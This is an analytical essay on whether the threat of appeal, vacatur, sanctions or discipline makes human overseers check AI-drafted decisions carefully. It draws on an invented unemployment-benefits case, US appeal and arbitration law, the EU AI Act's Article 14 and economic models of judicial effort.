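# Can the threat of later challenge keep human overseers of AI diligent?

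## What after-the-fact challenge is and whom it touches

Human oversight of AI means that a person checks what an AI system has produced before it takes effect, and answers for the result. Courts, agencies and companies rely on it wherever AI systems draft work with consequences. The overseer may be a judge signing a ruling, an arbitrator signing an award, a lawyer signing a brief or a claims reviewer signing a denial. Overseers' diligence, meaning the effort they put into checking, is hard to observe because a signature looks the same whether the draft was carefully checked or never read.

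After-the-fact challenge is any procedure that leaves the overseer alone during the work and lets other people contest the result, such as an appeal, a request to annul a decision or a request for a penalty. Its defenders hope that challenges will correct some errors and that overseers who fear them will check more carefully beforehand. But a procedure can correct errors without making anyone more careful.

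### An error in a benefits decision

In an invented case, Dana Reyes loses a warehouse job after missing a shift, and the state refuses her unemployment benefits. She contests the refusal before a referee, the state employee who hears such disputes, and testifies that she phoned her supervisor two hours before the shift. Her phone record is in the file. The agency's AI tool uses the transcript and documents to draft a decision denying her benefits on the grounds that she gave no notice. The referee skims the draft, finds it well written and signs it.

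The referee loses something by that signature only if the AI errs, the referee misses the error, somebody notices it, that person has the means to challenge it, the reviewing body agrees, and some of the resulting loss falls on the referee.

The error is realistic. In March 2026 Nevada was weeks away from using a Google-run tool that drafts rulings of this kind for a referee to sign. The Nevada Independent reported this in *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. In tests on old cases, the tool sometimes cited the wrong state law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency's director said it had fixed these faults. The contract required a 90 percent success rate, with state workers judging whether each decision was correct.

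Whether the referee catches the error depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it. This includes trusting that the output is complete: a draft that omits the phone record gives the referee no reason to look for one. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) attributes the bias to interacting technical, psychological and social factors. Working conditions can make it worse. Nevada's tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, and the agency expected human review to add 10 to 30 minutes. Morgan Shah, a legal-aid worker, told Gizmodo for its 2024 article *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* that the tool would save time only if the review was "very cursory". Under the plan Gizmodo described, a referee who agreed with a draft would only have to sign it, while one who disagreed would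 revise it and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), a commentary by a social psychologist, argues more generally that time pressure and productivity targets push officials to defer to AI.

Reyes can easily notice the mistake because she knows that she phoned. She probably wouldn't have noticed if the draft had cited the wrong statute. But she may well conclude that the referee disbelieved her, when the software had skipped a page. An opinion piece in The Nevada Independent pointed out that it was unclear whether Nevada's claimants would learn that an AI tool was processing their appeals.

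Even if Reyes suspects an error, going to court takes money and months, and a few weeks of benefits may not justify either. If she does sue, the court may be unable to help. Elizabeth Carmona, an attorney with Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact, so a fact that the AI invented might survive. If Reyes wins, the state pays her late. The referee's salary stays the same, and the referee may never learn of the reversal unless the agency tracks them.

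Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, a working paper on professional liability, expresses most of this chain as a formula. An AI system fails on a job with probability *p*, and the professional in charge rescues the job with probability *ρ*. If the professional doesn't rescue it, the client can prove the failure with probability *φ*, and then pursues the promised compensation *D* only if *D* at least covers the cost of pursuing it. When it does, a professional who bears the whole loss expects to pay *p* × (1 − *ρ*) × *φ* × *D* per job. Bauer assumes the cost reaches the right person because the professional has pledged *D* in advance, but a referee makes no such pledge.

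Because the terms multiply, the product shrinks quickly. If a tool only just meets Nevada's 90 percent bar, 100 of its 1,000 drafts are wrong. A referee who spends the expected 10 to 30 minutes on each draft might catch half of those errors. The remaining figures are made up, but if one in five of the 50 wronged claimants notices and sues, and the court sides with half of those who do, it reverses five decisions. If the referee had checked nothing, it would have reversed ten. The careful referee therefore spends 167 to 500 hours to avoid five reversals, though those hours also spare 50 people a wrong decision.

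### Who can start a challenge, and who pays

The procedures differ most in where the loss lands. The table gives the usual pattern in the United States.

| Procedure | Who can start it | Usual grounds | Who mainly bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | A party who lost | Errors of law, fact or procedure | The parties, who pay for more proceedings |
| Vacatur, also called annulment | Usually a party to the case or arbitration | Serious defects in the decision or in how it came about | The parties, who may have to start again |
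| Sanction | The opposing party, or the court itself | Breach of a duty owed to the court | The lawyer or other person at fault |
| Professional discipline | Usually anyone who files a complaint | Breach of professional rules | The professional, through a reprimand, suspension or loss of licence |

Arbitration shows the parties' burden most clearly. The two sides agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, and the resulting award binds them. The Federal Arbitration Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 9—Arbitration* (2024), lets a party ask a court to vacate the award. Its provisions on confirming, vacating and correcting awards contain no penalty for the arbitrator. If the deadline in the parties' agreement for making an award has not passed, the court may order a rehearing by the arbitrators, who usually charge for their time.

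*Hall Street Associates v. Mattel*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2008, illustrates how expensive a challenge can be. A dispute that began in 2001 between a landlord and a tenant came to include who should pay to clean up a polluted site. They later agreed to arbitrate that question, and their agreement required the court to overturn any award based on a legal error. The arbitrator ruled for the tenant, but a district court vacated the award, holding that he had wrongly declined to apply an Oregon drinking-water statute. The arbitrator then ruled for the landlord, an appeals court twice reversed the district court's rulings in the landlord's favour, and the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts without resolving the dispute. By then the two companies had been litigating for most of seven years. The opinion mentions no consequence for the arbitrator except that he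 had to decide the case again.

A sanction works differently because it penalizes the person who should have checked. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. If they do not, the court can fine the lawyer, either at the opponent's request or on its own initiative. If the opponent requested the sanction, the court can also order the lawyer to pay the opponent's legal fees, so the opponent has good reason to look for faults.

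Judges and arbitrators face much less risk of this kind. US law protects judges from damages suits over their judicial acts, and courts have extended similar protection to arbitrators. Anyone may file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge, but the chief judge who screens complaints can dismiss one that challenges the merits of a ruling. A judge who signs a mistaken AI draft mostly risks a damaged reputation, a poorer chance of promotion and having to redo the case. An arbitrator also depends on future appointments, so a vacated award could hurt if later parties hear of it. How much these consequences influence judges and arbitrators is an empirical question.

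Insurance can weaken the incentive a financial claim creates, even when the claim reaches the right person. In Bauer's model, if the insurer sets the premium without auditing how well the professional catches errors, the only cost to the professional that depends on this ability is the uninsured share of the loss. Bauer models a lasting skill rather than effort on a given occasion, but insurance priced without an audit reduces the reward for both.

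### How closely the reviewer looks

A challenge must also meet the standard of review, which sets how much a reviewing court defers to the original decision. An outline from the Ninth Circuit (2022), a US federal appeals court, sorts judges' decisions into three categories. The court reviews questions of law *de novo*, meaning with no deference. It reviews findings of fact for clear error, so a finding stands unless the reviewing judges are firmly convinced that it is wrong. It reviews discretionary decisions, such as whether to allow a postponement, only for abuse of discretion.

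Under these standards, a court is more likely to correct a mistake of law than a mistake of fact. If the draft in Reyes's case had applied the wrong statute, a court reviewing the law afresh could correct it. But the false statement that she gave no notice, on which her case depended, is a finding of fact, so the court would defer to it. An overseer who checked only as much as review made worthwhile would therefore verify the statutes and not the facts.

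Reviewing courts have good reason to defer on facts, because the person who heard the witnesses usually knows more than a court reading the transcript later. That reason is much weaker when software produced the finding from the same transcript and the person who heard the witnesses merely signed it, but the court sees only the signature and cannot tell that this happened.

Arbitral awards enjoy far more protection. Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act allows a court to vacate an award on four grounds:

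- someone procured the award by corruption, fraud or undue means;
- there was evident partiality or corruption in the arbitrators;
- the arbitrators were guilty of misconduct, such as refusing to hear relevant evidence, or of other misbehaviour that prejudiced a party's rights;
- the arbitrators exceeded their powers, or used them so imperfectly that they made no final and definite award.

The challenger must serve notice within three months of the award's filing or delivery. Section 11 separately lets courts correct evident miscalculations and similar mistakes.

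Neither carelessness nor error is on the list. In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter*, an insurer asked the courts to vacate an arbitrator's ruling that its contract with a paediatrician allowed class arbitration, in which one claimant proceeds on behalf of many. The U.S. Supreme Court (2013) unanimously refused. Justice Kagan wrote that a court may not overturn such a ruling merely because the arbitrator misread the contract, however badly, and that a judge may ask only whether he interpreted it at all. An arbitrator who adopts an AI system's bad reading of a contract would seem to be safe under that test. A party could reply that an arbitrator who signs an unread draft has interpreted nothing. Litigants have begun to make this argument, but proving it requires finding out what happened in private deliberations.

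The parties also cannot agree to a stricter test under the Act. In *Hall Street* the Supreme Court held that the statutory grounds are exclusive, which made the parties' clause allowing review for legal error unenforceable under the statute, though the Court left open other routes, such as state law. The majority wanted to preserve arbitration's "essential virtue of resolving disputes straightaway" and feared that full appeals would turn it into a prelude to litigation. Justice Stevens, dissenting, saw no reason to forbid a review clause that both sides had fairly negotiated. Under the majority's rule, a losing party usually cannot use an arbitrator's poor work to get the award overturned.

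### Correction, conformity and care

Review can have three different effects, and people who speak of it as "keeping decision-makers honest" tend to run them together.

Correction changes the outcome of the case under review. If a court orders the state to pay Reyes, she gets her money, whatever the referee does next.

Conformity changes later decisions to match the reviewer's views. Suppose the court also holds that a text message to a supervisor counts as notice, and referees across the state start ruling that way. They may be applying the court's opinion to drafts that they read no more closely than before.

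Care is a change in diligence, in which the referee starts opening the file and comparing it with the draft before signing. Only this effect addresses the problem of the unobserved overseer, and it is the hardest to see from outside. Reversals could fall because referees check more, or only because they have learned what the court likes.

*Hall Street* is a clear example of conformity. In his first award, the arbitrator considered the Oregon statute and concluded that it dealt with human health rather than environmental contamination. After the district court disagreed, he adopted the court's reading and reversed the result. Nothing in the Supreme Court's account suggests that he was careless the first time or worked harder the second. The appeals court later told the district court to confirm his original award unless one of the statutory grounds applied.

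### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, promotes careful oversight through the design of the AI system. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. For certain biometric identification systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

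None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 without changing its wording. This amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, which include public benefits and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. High-risk systems already on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late.

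Article 14 gives overseers the means to check but no motive to do so. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on the provider, while the deployer, the organisation using the system, chooses the overseers and runs the workplace where the bias arises. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. Proving that an overseer relied too heavily on a system requires knowing what the right decision would have been, and for many of overseers' decisions there may be no way to establish that.

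## Economic models of appeal and a decision-maker's effort

Economists have tried to work out when a right of appeal gives decision-makers a motive to check, which Article 14 does not provide. The first formal case for appeals, Shavell's *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), had little to do with motives. Shavell pointed out that losing parties often know when a tribunal has decided their case wrongly, so a higher tribunal that sits only when they complain can correct mistakes cheaply.

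Eleven years later, in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006), Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, also argued that the threat of appeal improves decisions before anyone appeals. His model deals with decision-makers who want the wrong outcome, but in later models, where decision-makers would rather not work, a right of appeal can make things worse.

### The range that escapes appeal

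In Shavell's model, an adjudicator, who could be a judge or a manager ruling on a promotion, chooses a number, such as the sum one party must pay the other. The adjudicator knows the correct number but prefers another, perhaps out of conviction or because of a bribe. Either party can appeal at a cost of *c*, and the appeals court then imposes the correct number.

Suppose the correct award is 100, an appeal costs each side 10, and the adjudicator would like to award 140. The party who must pay would lose 110 by appealing (100 for the award and 10 for the appeal) and so appeals anything above 110. The party who receives the money would keep 90 after an appeal and so appeals anything below 90. Any award from 90 to 110 stands, so the adjudicator can award at most 110 without an appeal. In general, if an appeal costs each side *c*, neither side appeals a decision that is within *c* of the correct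 one.

The adjudicator can make the same calculation. An award of 140 would provoke an appeal and be reduced to 100, while an award of 110 would stand, so he awards 110. If he had wanted to award 105, he would have done so, and the right of appeal would have made no difference.

Nobody appeals in this model, so the improvement from 140 to 110 costs almost nothing, though Shavell notes that society may have to spend something on appeals courts to make the threat believable. A penalty for reversal makes no difference, because the adjudicator already does better by avoiding the appeal. The cost of appealing matters a great deal, however. If the state paid 8 of the 10 that an appeal costs, the adjudicator would have to lower his award to 102, and if it paid all 10, he would have to award exactly 100.

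### Why appeals cost less than random monitoring

An authority could instead examine a random sample of decisions, correct the wrong ones and penalize whoever made them. If getting his way is worth 9 to the adjudicator and the authority examines one decision in ten, he expects to gain 8.1 by deviating, before any penalty. He would be penalized only one time in ten, so the penalty has to exceed 81 to deter him. The authority also has to keep paying for examinations even if every adjudicator behaves, because it cannot tell in advance which decisions are wrong. Shavell finds appeals cheaper because litigants can tell, and he describes appeals as "monitoring from below by an informed party".

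The threat of appeal costs less than audits, but Shavell shows formally that either system can be better. A harsh enough system of audits produces the correct award of 100, whereas the threat of appeal leaves the award at 110. When audits do secure the correct award, the choice depends on whether they cost more than the harm done by the deviation that remains under appeals.

The cost advantage depends on what the litigants know. Shavell suggests that something like an appeal could discipline agents outside the courts if a third person is well placed to see what the agent did or knew, can report it credibly, and has a reason to do so. He adds that one of these conditions often fails. Dana Reyes, the claimant in the invented benefits case, can report the missing phone call but cannot know whether the referee opened the file. On a point of law, an auditor with legal training would know more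 than she does, so the argument for relying on her no longer holds.

### Uncertain and one-sided appeals

The basic model has no appeals only because the adjudicator can predict exactly what will provoke one. Real adjudicators have to guess, since litigants differ in money and patience. Suppose that an appeal costs one payer in ten 5 and the others 10. An award of 105 will not be appealed, while an award of 110 has a one-in-ten chance of appeal. Suppose also that the adjudicator wants to award 140, and that his displeasure is the square of the distance from that figure, the form Shavell uses in his examples. His displeasure is then 1,225 at 105 and averages 970 at 110, so he prefers to award 110 and risk an appeal.

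A penalty for reversal now matters. In this example, a penalty above 2,550 on the same scale would push him down to 105. But some litigants now appeal, both sides pay for it, and the process can cost more than the better decisions are worth.

Sometimes only one side can appeal. Shavell's example is a Social Security benefits case, where usually only the claimant has a reason to appeal. A claimant who is entitled to 100 will appeal an award of 80 but not one of 140, so the threat of appeal deters only awards that are too low. An overseer of benefit decisions who cared only about avoiding appeals could do so by approving every claim without reading it.

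The threat of appeal can also make decisions worse when nobody can predict what the appeals court will decide, because adjudicators then aim at its average ruling. Shavell gives a case in which the correct decision is equally likely to be 1 or 2 and an appeal costs almost nothing. An adjudicator who would have chosen 1 moves to 1.49 to forestall an appeal, although the average, 1.5, is never the correct decision. If going above 1 does serious harm when 1 is correct, and falling short of 2 does very little harm when 2 is correct, the expected result is worse than it would have been without the threat of appeal.

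Letting appeals courts refuse cases also weakens the threat of appeal. Refusing an appeal that costs more than it is worth saves money in that case, but adjudicators notice and move further from the correct decision. In another of Shavell's examples, the correct decision is 10, and an adjudicator who would have chosen 8 chooses 6.54 instead once the court can refuse to hear appeals. A court would most readily refuse small claims.

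All of this assumes that the appeals court wants the correct decision. Shavell concedes that the appeals process would be worthless if the court's judges shared the adjudicator's preferences. A reviewer who relied on the same AI tool as the referee would create a similar problem, because the tool's mistake could look right to both.

### What a correct decision is worth to a judge

The adjudicator in Shavell's model knows the right answer but wants to give a different one. A referee who skims a draft, by contrast, has no stake in the outcome and does not know whether the draft is right. To keep an award within 10 of the correct figure, she would have to work out that figure, which is the work she is skipping. Shavell's result therefore applies to deliberate deviation and is little help in understanding laziness, since a model of diligence must make accuracy depend on effort.

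Feess and Sarel (2015), in *Judicial effort and the appeal system*, built one. Their judge decides a criminal case that has one correct result. With no effort she is right half the time, as if she had tossed a coin, and effort makes her right more often, with diminishing returns. If nobody can appeal, her utility is

*w* − cost(*e*) − *s*(1 − *p*)

Here *w* is her fixed salary, cost(*e*) is the burden of effort *e*, *p* is the probability that her decision is correct, and *s* is how much she dislikes a wrong result. She increases her effort until the burden of a little more would outweigh her dislike of the errors it would prevent.

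A right of appeal adds three quantities: the probability *f* that someone appeals, the probability *a* that the appeals court reaches the correct result, and the judge's dislike of reversal, *z*, which might come from embarrassment or a lost promotion. Her utility becomes

*w* − cost(*e*) − *s*[(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *f*(1 − *a*)] − *zf*[*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

The first square bracket is the probability that the final result is wrong, either because the judge errs and nobody appeals or because somebody appeals and the appeals court errs. The second bracket is the probability of reversal once somebody has appealed. It is the sum of the probability that the appeals court wrongly overturns a correct decision, *p*(1 − *a*), and the probability that it rightly overturns an error, (1 − *p*)*a*.

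Now hold *f* and *a* fixed, and compare what a correct decision is worth to her with what a wrong one is worth. Without appeals the difference is *s*. With appeals it is still *s* in the share of cases, 1 − *f*, where nobody appeals. In the remaining cases the final result depends on the appeals court alone, which is right with probability *a* whatever she did. Her own accuracy affects only the chance of reversal, which is *a* if she was wrong and 1 − *a* if she was right. Being right lowers that chance by 2*a* − 1, which is worth *z*(2*a* − 1) to her. Over all cases, then, a correct decision is worth

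(1 − *f*)*s* + *fz*(2*a* − 1)

This gives her a reason to work harder than she would without appeals only if it is more than *s*, which requires *z*(2*a* − 1) to be greater than *s*.

If an appeals court is right 90 percent of the time and a judge's dislike of error is 10, then 2*a* − 1 is 0.8 and *z* must exceed 12.5. The table shows what a correct decision is worth to the judge for different values of *z*.

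| Dislike of reversal (*z*) | No right of appeal | Appeals in 10% of cases | Appeals in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 9.4 | 7 |
| 12.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10.6 | 13 |

The appeal rate affects how much appeals help or hurt, but not which of the two they do. When appeals are rare, the effect is small either way. Berlemann and Christmann (2016), in *Do Judges React to the Probability of Appellate Review?*, found that judges in a German trial court put in less effort when an appeal was unlikely, as judges in the bottom row would.

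The accuracy of the appeals court matters more. If it were right only 60 percent of the time, it would overturn good decisions almost as often as bad ones, and *z* would have to exceed 50. Even with a perfect appeals court, *z* would have to exceed 10. In this version of the model, a judge works harder under threat of appeal only if she minds reversal more than being wrong.

### When careful work also helps the reviewer

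That condition describes a simplified case with a fixed appeal rate. Feess and Sarel defend this as a fair approximation, because poor litigants may never appeal and rich ones may appeal a correct decision to put pressure on their opponents. In their general model, careful work can also discourage appeals, which spares the judge some reversals but deprives some cases of review by a more accurate court.

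They object more strongly to treating the appeals court's accuracy as fixed. An appeals court usually works from the record the trial judge leaves. If she has established the facts properly and explained her reasons, the appeals court is also more likely to get the case right.

The numbers Feess and Sarel chose for a laboratory test illustrate how much it matters whether a judge's effort also makes the appeals court more accurate. Effort raises the judge's own accuracy from 50 to 70 percent, so without appeals it would raise the chance of a correct final result by 20 points. With appeals available, half of all cases are appealed. If the appeals court is right 70 percent of the time regardless of her effort, effort raises the chance of a correct final result only from 60 to 70 percent, which halves a conscientious judge's reason to work. If her effort also raises the appeals court's accuracy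 from 70 to 90 percent, that chance rises from 60 to 80 percent, the same 20 points as without appeals. Her effort then also cuts the chance of reversal from 25 to 17 percent, so if she dislikes reversal at all, she has more reason to work than she would without appeals.

If the appeal rate is fixed and a judge's extra effort improves the appeals court's accuracy at least as much as her own, she works at least as hard under appeal as she would without it, whatever her motives. The abstract of the published version, *Judicial Effort and the Appeals System* (2018), reports that the experiment supported a positive role for this link between a judge's effort and the appeals court's accuracy, as well as for the dislike of reversal and the wish to be right.

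The rule is hard to satisfy, but partly satisfying it still helps. In the earlier example, *s* = 10 and the appeals court is right 90 percent of the time. If the judge is right 70 percent of the time, and extra effort improves the appeals court's accuracy half as much as her own, the dislike of reversal she needs falls from 12.5 to 5.

Feess and Sarel argue that trial judges can rely more on appeals courts in civil-law systems than in common-law ones. In common-law countries such as the United States, appeals courts mostly defer to the trial judge on facts, so her factual errors make their decisions less accurate too. Civil-law appeals courts, as in much of continental Europe, can reconsider the whole case, so their accuracy depends less on hers. Feess and Sarel therefore propose, among other measures, restricting appeals to the facts found at trial.

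This seems to conflict with the earlier point that deference on facts gives an overseer no reason to check them, but both can be true because they apply to different people. An overseer who cares only about avoiding reversal will neglect whatever the court doesn't examine, while one who cares about the claimant will check those things most carefully, knowing that nobody else will. Close review is therefore better suited to the first kind of overseer, and narrow review to the second.

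Checking an AI draft probably helps a later reviewer less than conducting a trial does. A judge who questions a witness well creates evidence that would otherwise not exist, while a referee who compares a draft with the file mostly catches errors. The referee would help the reviewer more if she had to record which documents she had read and what she had changed.

### Free riding on the reviewer

*Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?* (Chopard, Marion and Roussey, 2014) gives the most direct argument that appeals can make a decision-maker less careful. The decision-maker in its model wants the final verdict to be right but dislikes effort. Litigants appeal only when she has made a mistake, and the appeals court reverses the mistake with a fixed probability *q*. Without appeals, each mistake lowers her utility by *s*, in the notation used above. With appeals, her expected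 loss from a mistake is (1 − *q*)*s* + *qz*, because she loses *s* if the mistake survives and *z* if the court reverses it.

If *s* is 10, *z* is 5 and *q* is 0.9, her expected loss from a mistake falls from 10 to 5.5, and she takes less care. If *z* is 20, it rises to 19, and she takes more. The threshold is *z* = *s*, as it is for Feess and Sarel's judge when the appeals court is perfect. When *z* is below *s*, she free rides, taking less care because she expects someone else to catch the error.

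This model differs from Shavell's in what the decision-maker wants. Shavell's adjudicator loses when the appeals court imposes the correct award, so he tries to keep the case from reaching it, whereas the decision-maker here is relieved when the court corrects her mistake. Chopard and colleagues note that Shavell considered effort in an extension of his 1995 article, but he gave his judges no motive except fear of reversal. This is the case where *s* is zero, and appeals can only make the judges work harder.

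Much of the paper concerns crime, where the result on effort is less clear-cut. Appeals make guilty defendants more likely to end up convicted, which deters some offences. With fewer guilty people on trial, effort that mainly prevents wrongful acquittals is useful less often. In the published version, *Does the Appeals Process Reduce the Occurrence of Legal Errors?* (2018), appeals may reduce effort and accuracy when the decision-maker cares more about errors than about her reputation, few potential offenders stand to gain much from crime, and extra effort prevents wrongful acquittals more than wrongful convictions. The first condition has an obvious counterpart when a referee reviews a benefits decision, but the other two do not.

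Appeals can reduce the number of wrong results even when they make an overseer less careful, because they correct some of the errors. If challenges correct 90 percent of errors, the overseer would have to make more than ten times as many to leave the public worse off. Few systems correct close to that share. In the made-up Nevada figures, the court corrected five of the 50 errors that a careful referee missed, or 10 percent. If the possibility of appeal made her slightly less careful, so that she missed 56 errors instead of 50, more claimants would end up with a wrong decision than if nobody could appeal.

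A referee who knew that the court left nine errors in ten uncorrected would have almost no reason to relax. The larger danger is a referee who overrates the court and assumes that someone will later catch any error that matters.

Two of the model's assumptions are questionable. The first is that the probability of reversal is fixed, which Feess and Sarel argue is the more serious problem because it rules out the possibility that careful work helps the appeals court. The second is that litigants appeal only errors. If that were true, an appeals court could reverse every decision that reached it without reading the file, and then every loser would appeal. Shavell had made the same assumption, and Edward Schwartz criticized him for supposing that appeals judges infer nothing from the fact that someone has appealed. Shavell did not accept the criticism in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*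 (1996). His 1995 article had already argued that courts should avoid such inferences because they would invite baseless appeals.

In the United States the prosecution cannot appeal an acquittal. In Shavell's model, this only removes the threat of reversal for wrongful acquittals. In Chopard and colleagues' model, it also means that no higher court can correct a wrongful acquittal, so a conscientious judge keeps more of her reason to avoid one than she would if the prosecution could appeal.

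### Appeals that depend on the loser's resources

Chopard and colleagues treat the chance of reversal as a constant. Hübert (2019), in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, makes it depend on who lost. The judge in his model favours neither side. She decides how much effort to put into the case, may learn something about its merits, and rules. The loser then decides how hard to search for a mistake, which is easier for a party with more money and better lawyers. The appeals court reverses if the loser demonstrates a mistake and otherwise generally affirms.

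In Shavell's model, both litigants know the correct decision from the start, and appealing costs them the same. In Hübert's model, litigants have to discover a mistake, and some are much better at it than others. He points out that about 25 percent of the federal civil cases filed in 2016 had a plaintiff without a lawyer, while only about 3 percent had a defendant without one.

One of Hübert's graphs is based on costs that make searching nearly twice as expensive for the plaintiff as for the defendant. If the judge considers the case evenly balanced and rules wrongly, a losing plaintiff will expose the mistake 25 percent of the time and a losing defendant 45 percent. A judge who wants to avoid reversal should therefore rule against the plaintiff. By Hübert's formula, if she dislikes a reversal six times as much as she values a correct result, she will rule for the plaintiff only when she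 is at least 56 percent sure that the plaintiff is right, while an impartial judge would do so whenever she was more than 50 percent sure.

A judge who is indifferent to reversal leans much further in the other direction, toward the plaintiff. She rules for the plaintiff even when she thinks the plaintiff has only about a 30 percent chance of being right, because she leaves it to the richer defendant's lawyers to prove her wrong, and if she is wrong they probably will.

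As in the other models, as long as the judge's work yields reliable information, appeals make her work harder if she cares more about avoiding reversal than about reaching a correct result, and less hard if she cares more about the correct result. Hübert adds that in both cases a judge who leans towards one side can put less effort into close cases than an even-handed judge would, because she either has less reason to worry about reversal or trusts the stronger party to find the mistake.

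Inequality between litigants can bias results even when the judge does not act strategically. *Rent Seeking and Bias in Appeals Systems* models a contest between the parties and finds that the possibility of appeal raises the favourite's chance of winning, because the favourite has more reason than the underdog to invest in the first round.

Hübert's model suggests that overseers of AI-assisted work would be more careless with some claimants than with others. An overseer who can see which claimants have lawyers could read only those claimants' files and sign the rest unread. Few of the people she wronged would be able to prove it, so the appeals record would look reassuring.

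All three effort models suggest reducing free riding by penalizing reversal more heavily. Feess and Sarel suggest making promotion depend heavily on a low reversal rate. *Incentivizing Work to Be Reviewed* (2026) gives a reason to monitor reversals instead of final results. If later review reaches the truth regardless of the first report, a correct final result reveals little about whether the first person worked, but whether the first report survives review shows whether it was correct. When an employer can compare the first report directly with the truth, the cheapest contract pays a bonus for a correct report equal to the cost of effort divided by the accuracy that effort adds. For example, if effort costs the worker 2 and adds 20 percentage points of accuracy, the bonus is 10.

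Reversals are a poorer measure when they depend on the loser's resources. In Hübert's model, once a judge cares more about avoiding reversal than about reaching the correct result, making reversal worse for her leads her to favour whichever party can mount the better appeal even more. Her reversal rate may then fall, which a promotion committee would count in her favour.

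## Why rare AI errors weaken the threat

The judges in these models decide cases from scratch. An overseer of AI instead starts with a draft that is probably right, and her checking changes it less often as the AI system improves. The threat of challenge applies only to errors she misses, so it weakens as errors become rarer, even if reviewing courts stay just as strict.

### The overseer's calculation

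Let *p* be the probability that the AI system gets a draft wrong (in Feess and Sarel's model, *p* stood for the judge's accuracy). The overseer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, and *c*(*e*) is the burden on her in time and tedium. If the draft contains an error, she catches it with probability *q*(*e*). If she misses it, somebody notices, challenges and proves the error with probability *d*, and she then loses *L*, which could be a fine, lost work or a damaged reputation. Bauer's formula for professional liability has the same form, except that here the overseer chooses her effort separately for each draft.

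Her expected cost per draft is

*c*(*e*) + *p* × [1 − *q*(*e*)] × *d* × *L*

A little more effort raises the first term and lowers the second. She stops where the two changes cancel out, which is where

*p* · *d* · *L* · *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

The prime marks stand for rates of change, so *q*′(*e*) is how much a little more effort improves her chance of catching an error, and *c*′(*e*) is how much that extra effort adds to her burden.

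For example, let *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = 100*e*². Catching half the errors then costs her $25 per draft, and catching all of them costs $100. The equation becomes *pdL* = 200*e*. If the AI system errs in 10 percent of drafts, and a missed error has a 20 percent chance of being traced to her and costs her $5,000 when it is, then *pdL* is $100 and she chooses an effort of 0.5.

If a better system errs in only 1 percent of drafts, her effort falls to 0.05, or about 25 cents' worth of checking. Restoring it to 0.5 would require raising the penalty to $50,000. Better detection alone could not restore it, because *d* cannot exceed 1. Even if every missed error were later detected, the old penalty would produce an effort of only 0.25.

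| AI error rate | Effort at *d* = 20%, *L* = $5,000 | Drafts with an uncaught error | Penalty needed for an effort of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0% | $2,500 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5% | $5,000 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 3.75% | $10,000 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.95% | $50,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.1% | $500,000 |

The figures depend on the cost curve, but the last column would grow at the same rate for any *q* and *c*, because a tenfold fall in *p* requires a tenfold rise in *d* × *L* to keep effort the same.

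*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) has a similar result for a person who must either accept an AI system's answer or work the problem out herself. She accepts whenever the system's chance of being right is at least her own minus a discount for the effort she saves. She may therefore rationally defer to a system she knows is less accurate than she is.

An overseer's effort depends on what she believes *p* to be. An overseer who hasn't noticed that the tool improved keeps checking at 0.5, and one who thinks a tool with a 1 percent error rate errs once in a thousand drafts barely checks. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this kind of misperception. In its model, workers' beliefs about the AI system help determine whether a more capable system produces better joint work.

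### When less checking is efficient

When the error rate falls from 10 to 1 percent, the overseer nearly stops checking (second column of the table), but the share of drafts that go out wrong still falls from 5 to 0.95 percent (third column). Claimants are much better off with the more accurate tool.

A more accurate tool does not always make the final product better. At an error rate of 20 percent, the overseer in the example has so much to fear that she catches every error, so halving the rate to 10 percent makes the final product worse. More errors can also get through if a better tool is used more. An agency that processed 1,000 drafts with the 10 percent tool would let 50 errors through, but if the better tool led it to process 10,000, it would let through 95.

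Whether the overseer checks too little depends on *H*, the harm an error does to everyone. Society gains from more checking until *p* · *H* · *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*), which is her own equation with *H* in place of *d* × *L*. The right amount of checking therefore also falls as the AI system improves. If an error does $5,000 of harm and the error rate is 1 percent, the best effort is 0.25, at which harm and checking together cost $43.75 per draft. At her actual effort of 0.05, the total is $47.75. Forcing her back up to 0.5 would raise it to $50, the same as if nobody read the drafts.

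She does fall short, though, because *d* × *L* is only $1,000, a fifth of the harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proves more generally that organisations that deploy AI verify too little whenever they bear less than the full harm, and that verification disappears as their share approaches zero. Many overseers, like the referee in Dana Reyes's case, bear a very small share.

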